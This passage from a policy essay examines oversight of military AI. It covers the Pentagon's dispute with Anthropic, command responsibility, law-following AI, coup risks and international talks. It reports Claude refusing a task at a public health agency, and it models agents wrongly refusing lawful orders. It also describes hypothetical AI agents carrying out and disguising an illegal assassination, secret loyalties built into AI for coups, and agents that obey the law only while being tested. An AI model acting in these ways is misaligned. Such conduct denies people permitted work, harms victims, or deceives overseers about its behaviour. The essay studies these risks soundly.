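For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude and contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Despite the dispute, the government has discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

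### Trump's terms for suppliers

In response to the dispute, Trump issued a memorandum in June, NSPM-11, that covers every supplier. Agencies must use contract terms to ensure that no company can block, disable, weaken or significantly change an AI system the agency relies on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as a ban on taking such actions without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies could lose their contracts.

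The ban on remote interference is sensible because a unit needs to know that the model it is using is the same one it tested. The Claude models in the Pentagon's systems seem to meet this condition already, since Anthropic has no access to them. The rule matters more for a service that runs on the computers of the company that provides it, which could replace the model overnight or cut off access.

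When the seller finds a dangerous fault, the rule may force the unit to keep using the faulty model until officials approve a correction. A contract could require the company to warn users at once, so that commanders can stop using the affected function while testers check the new version. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will do everything its users ask. A model may refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, as Claude did at the public health agency. Only tests on realistic tasks are likely to reveal such refusals in advance.

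Trump has also made it harder for Congress to learn about these models from their makers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, an executive order of November 20 requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal discussions confidential. Officials might therefore be able to stop a company from giving a committee the test results it sent to the Pentagon.

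### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for "any lawful use" is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Feaver's "right to be wrong" supports the same conclusion, because an elected government that is free to reject its officers' lawful advice should hardly have to defer more to a contractor.

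Limits set by suppliers could also cause practical problems. If five suppliers each banned different uses, a staff officer would have to remember which model she may use for which job. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits, but even a rarely used exception process could dangerously delay a commander under missile attack.

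The case for letting suppliers set limits is strongest where there are few legal rules. No American statute specifies how far an autonomous weapon may act without a person, so allowing "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the officials who want to use the model. A company that declines to sell for one purpose also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that Congress had not aimed the 2018 law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

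A supplier's limits are still a weak check. Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use. Companies can also drop their limits when a large contract is at stake, and a rival without limits can replace a company that keeps them.

A company's limits on its model's use may be more useful as a warning. A company that says its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill has tested that model more than anyone else. A minister may overrule the company, but should first ask for the test results and get a second opinion from testers who did not negotiate the contract. Hegseth's point that other suppliers had never raised such concerns does not show that their models are more reliable. Those suppliers may have found no problem, not looked for one, or kept quiet. Anthropic warned in its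 petition that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If companies share that fear, they will have less reason to tell the government about their models' weaknesses.

Vinh Nguyen, who assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Congress should set the limits. This would answer the objection to rule by unelected executives without leaving the government to define its own powers. The Senate committee's June draft would have addressed part of the dispute by restricting the use of AI to monitor people in the United States. Unlike a clause in Anthropic's contract, such a law would apply to any model the Pentagon used.

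## Who is responsible when a supervised system causes unlawful harm?

A law that limits how armed forces use AI has little effect unless someone is held responsible for breaking it. Not every civilian death in war is unlawful. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that target civilians or are expected to cause them excessive harm relative to the military advantage, and it requires attackers to take feasible care. A mistaken strike that kills civilians may therefore be a war crime by an individual, a breach by the state, or lawful.

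### What a commander answers for

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he culpably failed to prevent or punish. The United States helped establish the principle after the Second World War, when a military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops in the Philippines.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the first of two treaties that now set out when superiors are responsible for their subordinates' breaches. Under *Article 86* (1977), in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) database, superiors are not excused if they failed to take "all feasible measures within their power" when they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. Article 87 of the *Protocol Additional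 to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977) requires states to make commanders prevent breaches, teach their troops the law and act against violators.

The second treaty, the Rome Statute, created the International Criminal Court. Its Article 28 sets one test for military commanders and a more lenient one for civilians. The test for commanders appears in Public.Law's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, and the test for civilians appears in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

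| Rule | Superior | Knowledge of the subordinates' crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 86 | Any | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commander, or someone effectively acting as one | Knew or "should have known" |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as most ministers | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them |

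A general who never asks for reports may have no information of the kind Article 86 describes, but a court applying the Rome Statute can ask why he didn't seek it. The ICRC also holds that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can be liable, though not automatically for every crime their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, a minister who avoids learning about crimes is less likely to be held liable than a general who does the same.

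Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to either treaty. But the ICRC's factsheet on command responsibility describes the basic rule as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaties.

### Why a machine is not a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility can be extended to treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, so that its commander might answer for its "crimes". A commander can replace such a weapon, withdraw it, or limit where and when it operates, much as she can with troops.

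Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they have. Command is a relationship between people. Commanders can train soldiers in the law, rely on their common sense, discipline them or send them for trial, but they cannot punish a drone or refer it to a prosecutor, so they could not carry out half the duties that the doctrine of command responsibility gives them.

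The doctrine also requires someone below the commander to have committed a crime, and most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias think the physical act is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier whom a court excuses, perhaps for a mental disorder, while his superior remains liable. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Her view is more convincing because the alternative could make commanders criminals for malfunctions they could not have foreseen.

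But her view has the awkward consequence that if an operator honestly doesn't know his weapon will hit civilians, he probably commits no war crime, and then his superior cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

Lawyers can instead rely on the commander's own duties. Article 57 of Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. These duties apply whether the attack relies on a rifle, a drone or a computer-generated list of names. Spadaro argues that they imply a duty to understand the weapon. A commander should make sure that operators know its faults and how to switch it off, set limits on its use, and obtain reports on what it hit.

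These duties are well suited to overseeing machines, but international law provides only weak penalties for neglecting them. Spadaro notes that failing to take precautions is not itself an international crime, though the state may be held responsible. National military law can go further. American courts-martial, for example, can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for simple neglect.

### When the error rate is known

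Suppose a manufacturer reports that its drone attacks the wrong vehicle on 1% of missions. A commander who orders 300 missions should expect about three wrong attacks, and has only a 5% chance of none. She knows that her orders will probably kill someone they shouldn't, but she doesn't know whom or when.

That knowledge alone does not make her a war criminal, just as knowing that some shells go astray does not make a gunner one. Spadaro explains that most crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, and that the court's appeal judges have interpreted this to mean virtual certainty about future events. Protocol I forbids "wilful" attacks on civilians, which the ICRC's commentary takes to include reckless ones, but using a weapon that errs less often than the alternatives is hardly reckless.

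The published rate matters more for precautions. A commander has to ask whether it holds where she is fighting. Even if a detector did well in testing, most of its alerts can be false in a valley with few targets. If she approved strikes there on alerts alone, the manufacturer's figure would be a poor defence, since her intelligence staff could have told her that targets were rare.

Strictly, "should have known" in Article 28 refers to crimes by a commander's subordinates, not errors by her software. It would apply if her operators kept striking after realising that most alerts were false, and she would then have to explain why she had not noticed.

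An army might avoid measuring a system's errors so that nobody could prove what its officers knew. This would protect them less under the Rome Statute's test than under Article 86, because a court applying the Statute can ask what a competent commander would have found out.

### One flaw and two commanders

Suppose testers discover that a drone that hunts missile launchers along a desert road mistakes three in ten water tankers for launchers. If ten tankers use the road each night and the drone examines them all, the chance that it attacks at least one that night is about 97%.

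In the first case, the drone has already malfunctioned and killed a tanker driver. Nobody had expected the malfunction, so the operator probably committed no war crime. Spadaro argues that this first malfunction puts both the operator and the commander on notice. The colonel and the operator then read the testers' report. The colonel could ground the drone, move it to a road without civilian traffic, or make the operator confirm each target. Instead, she tells the operator to fly as usual, and the drone kills a second driver that night.

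A prosecutor could charge the colonel directly for ordering the mission and, if the operator is guilty, could also charge her as his superior. She was plainly reckless. It is harder to say whether a 97% chance of hitting some tanker amounts to "virtual certainty", and no international court appears to have tried such a case. If she had required confirmation of each target and the operator had made an honest mistake, the case against her would be weak.

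In the second case, the testers send their report to a captain in the maintenance section, who files it with the routine software notices. The colonel and the operator never learn of the report, and a driver dies. The operator had no guilty state of mind, so on Spadaro's reading the colonel is not liable as his superior, even if she should have known about the flaw.

Her own conduct still matters. If she ordered staff to bring her all fault reports within a day and checked that they did, she has a good defence. If she told them to stop bothering her with problems, her army would have grounds to discipline her, though an international conviction would be unlikely. The captain may also have neglected his duty. The two unproven accounts of the school strike in Minab differ in a similar way: in one, a note never reached the right staff, and in the other, commanders set warnings aside.

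An investigator needs records to tell these cases apart. The Cove suggests that an operator state aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. The unit would then record the model and the checks made. The procedure would take a few seconds and show what the commander had heard, but not what someone had kept from her.

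### The responsibility gap

The second driver may have died without anyone being guilty of a crime. Andreas Matthias described the general problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

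In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. He argued that blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned buyers that the weapon would make its own choices. The commander did not make those choices and could not predict them, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do.

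Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims will find it hard to exercise their right to a remedy if they cannot establish who decided to kill or how that decision was made.

One reply is that Sparrow should look for responsibility in the decision to launch the weapon. A commander can be responsible for the risk she took then, even if she could not predict the particular harm, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can be responsible without knowing which child it will bite. This reply works well for the first tanker case, but it works for the second only if somebody should have discovered the risk.

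Others point out that deaths for which no one is to blame are common in war. Spadaro cites Kevin Jon Heller's view that critics overstate the accountability gap. Sparrow could answer that existing gaps are no reason to buy weapons that widen them.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that the more important issue is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that states have a duty to regulate its design so that it does. If using a weapon instead of soldiers would halve the civilian deaths in a battle, then rejecting it because no one could be held responsible for the remaining deaths would mean that more civilians die. But outsiders can accept that argument only if they can see the weapon's error rates, which armies rarely publish.

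A state could also name a person who accepts responsibility in advance, as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015. That works for resignations and dismissals but works badly for prison sentences, because accepting responsibility does not give an official the power to prevent an unpredictable failure. Spadaro quotes Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to hold commanders criminally liable for actions they could neither predict nor punish.

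A responsibility gap therefore exists for criminal punishment when everyone took reasonable care. It is probably narrower than Sparrow feared, because testers or engineers knew about many of the failures that seem unpredictable to operators.

### Blame that lands on the operator

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. The Navy's first investigation of the *John S. McCain* collision fits this pattern because it blamed the crew and not the design of their steering screens.

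People can also shift blame onto the system. Peter Asaro, a philosopher interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, warns of people who blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause. A ministry could easily blame the software in public while still faulting the operator in his personnel file.

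Investigators can guard against this by first asking who could have prevented the death, and when. The tanker drone's operator had a few seconds to prevent it, the captain had days, and the officials who approved the drone may have had months.

### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. According to the ICRC's casebook, international law traditionally treats violations as committed by states. Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

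Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat an attack as the weapon's own act. If a court accepted one, a state might argue that no member of its forces had acted. The simpler view is that whoever launches the weapon carries out the attack, as with a missile, and that the state is responsible for that person's conduct. Even then, the state can argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule.

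After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody stood trial. China was powerful enough to insist on payment, but a family in a poor country usually cannot sue a foreign state over an act of war, and its government may not press the claim.

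Oxford Political Review suggests the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a model. The treaty requires its members to clear mined land under their control and asks them to help survivors if they can, without anyone having to prove who laid a particular mine. States could likewise set up a fund for people injured by autonomous weapons. It would compensate victims faster than a trial, but it would not deter a reckless commander.

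### When the leader gives the unlawful order

Command responsibility assumes that subordinates commit crimes and that their superiors should stop them. But superiors sometimes order crimes themselves, and then the last safeguard is a subordinate who refuses to obey.

American troops must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful, but they must disobey one that is clearly unlawful. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The agents find the rival's travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, making the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. Some lawyers read a 2024 Supreme Court ruling as protecting a president from prosecution for such an order, while others dispute this. Even if the president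 were immune, the order would be unlawful and a human soldier would have to refuse it.

Software has no such duty in law today. It also lacks a soldier's other reasons to hesitate, such as conscience and fear of prison. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars there disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI. But few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI less than it would deter the government's officials.

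*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a wider danger. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. If AI systems can do their work, far fewer people need to cooperate. The paper describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally, insiders could build in secret loyalties that testers miss, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

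One good objection is that a usurper would still need people to fuel and repair the machines, run the ports and collect taxes, and those people could go on strike. Another is that he would have to rely on systems without necessarily being able to check that they would obey him. A third is that human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers have carried out most coups. American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. A few soldiers refused, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and some survivors, but most of the killing had already happened.

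No leader has yet taken power in this way, so the argument rests on history and a forecast of what AI will do. It still gives legislators a reason to ask who can give orders to a large force of drones and how many other people would have to agree.

### AI that refuses

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out legal ones. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that break the law for their masters when they expect to get away with it. Programmers would not have to write each statute into code, because language models can already read laws and reason about them. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) also makes this condition central. The government could still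 use AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues think it may need to keep up with foreign rivals.

Deciding what the law requires is hard. An agent could predict how a court would rule, but many limits on presidents and armies never reach a court. The workshop report raises the question of whether an agent should follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and whoever makes that choice gains some power over every order. A leader could also lie about the facts. An agent that would refuse to kill a senator might destroy a house with the senator inside if its orders described the house as an enemy command post. A soldier could believe the same lie, though one who grew up nearby might not.

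In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can durably embed legal compliance in AI agents. An agent that recognises it is being tested may obey the law only during the test. A government that controls an agent could also remove that compliance by retraining it.

Armed forces will worry more about refusals of lawful orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and an agent refuses every unlawful order but also 1% of lawful ones. It would block about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. In combat, those refusals could get people killed, so commanders would demand an override, which a leader planning a crime would also use.

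A narrower rule would help. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the core of criminal and constitutional law most important, and do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. An agent might refuse outright only a short list of acts, such as attacking domestic political opponents, legislators or courts, and refer other doubts to a military lawyer. Few genuine orders would resemble these acts, so the refusals would rarely obstruct a commander. Overriding a refusal could require approval from a second official whom the leader cannot dismiss alone, and immediate notice to Congress.

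## How do other states and international agreements arrange oversight?

Notifying Congress suits the United States because Congress already has a legal right to be told about some waivers. Britain's Parliament has no equivalent right, and China's legislature answers to the Communist Party. Despite these differences, four questions apply to every country: who must approve a military AI system, what information they must receive, who checks independently, and what happens after a failure.

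### Britain sorts systems by risk

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers ordinary software as well as drones and robots, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Staff assess a system's ethical risk, and the result determines how senior its approver must be.

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems based on the type of weapon. The British approach considers the harm a mistake could cause, so software that only proposes targets can also need senior approval, because an error could kill people even though a person fires the weapon. Ministers and generals can delegate decisions about lower-risk software, such as a program that sorts leave requests, to junior staff.

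Senior review depends on an earlier risk rating, so if a project team underrates the risk of its own targeting tool, no senior official will see it. People outside the project could guard against this by re-rating a sample of the systems marked low-risk. The public cannot judge how good the ratings are, because the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, has not been released.

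The UK Ministry of Defence says that every organisation within it has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. A minister who hears about a faulty model therefore knows whom to contact, whereas some American offices could not tell auditors who would monitor their systems. But a nominated officer may still lack the time, the technical staff or the power to stop a project.

The cover note to JSP 936 also calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" and says that supporting tools are still in development. The ministry has since issued a handbook which, according to Burges Salmon, treats assurance as a process that staff repeat throughout a system's life. The handbook uses system cards, short documents that typically record what a system is for, how it performs and where it fails. A good card would give an approving officer much of what a commander needs to know, as long as someone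 updates it when the model changes.

The UK Ministry of Defence has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel for outside advice since 2021, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The panel cannot block a project. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a discussion of how Urgent Capability Requirements, the fast route for buying equipment that troops need at once, might have to change for AI. Pressure to supply troops quickly also leads to waivers in the United States.

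The ministry also needs staff who can tell a good system from a bad one. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up buying but have not dealt with what is unusual about AI. It recommends that the ministry become an "intelligent customer" and help build a market of trusted companies that check AI systems. These companies could do some of the independent testing that an ethics panel cannot, though they would depend on the ministry for work.

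### What the House of Lords asked for

In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee called for a working definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, better procurement, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also wanted Parliament to have enough information to scrutinise decisions before they were final.

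The UK Government's 2024 *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* says that "accountability for military effects can never be delegated to a machine". Ministers declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. There is a reasonable case for that, since a definition can go out of date and a manufacturer can design around it. But until someone decides which systems count as autonomous weapons, a committee that asks how many Britain owns cannot get a useful answer.

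The UK Parliament approves defence spending, and its committees can question ministers, but no statute requires the Ministry of Defence to tell Parliament when it approves an autonomous weapon. The House of Lords asked the ministry to publish the minutes of its ethics panel, and the ministry has published some.

Britain's record after failures is mixed. The ministry's summary of the Tornado inquiry explained in detail why a Patriot crew had shot down a British jet, killing the British airmen aboard, while the American summary on the F/A-18 left the main question unanswered. For its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the ministry acknowledged one civilian death while estimating that its strikes had killed or wounded more than 4,000 fighters. Outside monitors found it hard to believe that so few civilians had died. If a ministry seldom detects civilian deaths, it cannot learn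 how often software contributed to them.

### Australia, NATO and borrowed software

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to "all stages of the technology lifecycle". Australia described a similar approach to autonomous weapons in a 2019 paper for international talks. Under that approach, control begins with design and testing, continues through training and limits on each mission, and ends with an evaluation after the attack. This divides the work among people who each know part of it. The final evaluation is valuable because it can give testers real results, a step many approval policies neglect.

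National rules are least useful when the software belongs to an ally, as in The Cove's scenario. Australian policy can govern what a commander does with the ally's recommendation, but Australian officials did not approve the model and may never have seen its test results. The commander could insist on independent evidence for every target the software recommends, but a small force in a large coalition may have little evidence of its own.

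NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. "Governability" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system. In 2022, NATO also set up a review board to turn the principles into a certification standard. The principles are political commitments, however, and each member decides how to apply them to its own forces. NATO could help by sharing test results among its 32 members.

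In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. That is fast for an alliance of its size, and the system lets officers from many countries work with the same operational picture. There appears to be no public account of how NATO checked the software against its own principles or what each member learned about the software's error rates.

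### What is known about China

China's stated policy is similar to that of its rivals. In 2021 it called on states to keep weapons that use AI under human control, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly. A weapon would be banned only if it met all five criteria: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a working abort button would fall outside the ban even if nobody ever used the button. China can therefore support the ban and still build almost any weapon it wants.

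The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, so the party has far more people watching its officers than most governments do. Commissars have traditionally focused on loyalty, but loyal officers can still misjudge an AI detection system. There is no public evidence showing whether commissars or anyone else can stop a system because its tests were poor.

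| Question | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve? | Three senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Someone whose rank depends on the assessed risk | Not public |
| What information must they receive? | Test results, safeguards and a legal review | An ethical risk assessment, and a legal review for weapons | Not public |
| Who checks independently? | A testing office inside the Pentagon; Congress and its auditors outside it | Parliamentary committees and auditors; an ethics panel advises | No known body outside the party's control |
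| What happens after a failure? | Military investigations, with some reports to Congress | Military inquiries, with no special duty to report AI failures to Parliament | Not public |

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions binds many states to check new weapons in advance. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers carry out these reviews. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects. They can also attach conditions. For example, they might approve a drone that hunts missile launchers for use over empty desert but not over towns.

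More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about 20 are publicly known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. Others may review weapons without saying so. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The protocol does not require a state to show its reviews to anyone, so a state that skips one may never face a complaint. States have reason to keep reviews secret because they can reveal what a weapon cannot do, but a state could publish its procedure and the number of weapons it reviewed each year without helping an enemy.

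Lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a "weapon, means or method of warfare" and therefore needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article's purpose favours reviewing such software, because a list of names can determine who dies as much as the missile does.

Software also changes after its legal review. If a new version arrives every 30 days and a full review takes six weeks, the lawyers will finish 12 days after the version they studied has been replaced. Testing has the same problem. If testers repeated a 299-encounter trial of a launcher-hunting drone after each monthly update, they would need almost 3,600 encounters a year to cover one type of terrain.

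A workable review would approve a set of conditions instead of a single version. The lawyers could specify the types of target, the terrain and the highest error rate they would accept, and engineers would rerun a standard set of tests after every update. The lawyers would review the weapon again if it failed a test or gained a new function. This would save much of the lawyers' time but little of the testers'. It would fail if engineers tuned each version to pass the same tests, so the testers would need to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

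### Promises about senior officials and training

States have found it easier to agree on nonbinding texts than on binding ones. One such text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and issued in final form that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

Under the declaration, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and use of military AI where the consequences could be serious. The text is not limited to autonomous weapons, so it also covers targeting software. Armed forces should also train those who "use or approve the use" of AI to understand its limits well enough to make judgments in context and to reduce automation bias. On this wording, both the general who approves a system and the analyst who uses it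 need training. Other measures cover legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, records that auditors can follow, and the ability to switch a system off.

The declaration does not specify how senior the officials must be, what evidence they should see or how long the training should last. A state could meet the training requirement with a demanding exam or a 45-minute online course. The final version omits the first version's promise of human control over nuclear decisions.

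The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed. The two largest military powers stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific, which is better evidence of their intentions than their endorsement of the first one.

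### The Geneva talks

States discuss binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The draft combined language from both sides of a long dispute over wording, calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

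The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining such weapons. By then, more than 70 states considered the experts' draft good enough to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a UN General Assembly resolution won even wider support in October. Such resolutions express governments' opinions but do not bind them.

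The decisive meeting was the convention's review conference in Geneva, from November 16 to 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But all 128 members had to agree, and *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, Reuters, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

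*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and later just an instrument. At about 2 a.m. the draft still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 those words had gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", reportedly because the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

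The experts have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it will be binding, and any member can block that decision. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement in a divided world. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations at once. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the deal a glass either half full or half empty.

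Russia argues that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. Their position has some merit. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires commanders to verify targets, and a badly written treaty could prohibit the automatic guns that protect a base from rockets. Any treaty would also be hard to enforce, because a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator, and an inspector could not know whether someone changed that setting after the inspection.

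Supporters of a treaty reply that lawmakers wrote those rules for human decisions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) mainly objects that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. This objection applies more to a drone that searches a town for an hour than to a gun that covers three kilometres of empty ground. It is a good argument for limits on area and time, but a weaker one for banning every weapon that selects its own targets.

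The experts have already agreed on limits of this kind, though not as binding rules. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier report by the group affirmed that states should restrict the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately. A careful commander would give an artillery unit similar orders. A treaty making these limits binding would be modest, but it would give a minister something definite to ask about.

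Governments that don't want to wait could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. No state could then veto the text, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined, which probably wouldn't include the United States and Russia. Members can also leave, as several European countries have left the mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

### Which promises have changed practice?

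| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Yes, the states that joined | The United States, Israel and India, among others |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | China and Russia |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | Politically, not legally | States outside the alliance |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | No | The United States and China |
| General Assembly resolution, 2026 | No | Russia opposed earlier resolutions |
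| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Only to further talks | Nobody, because it needed consensus |

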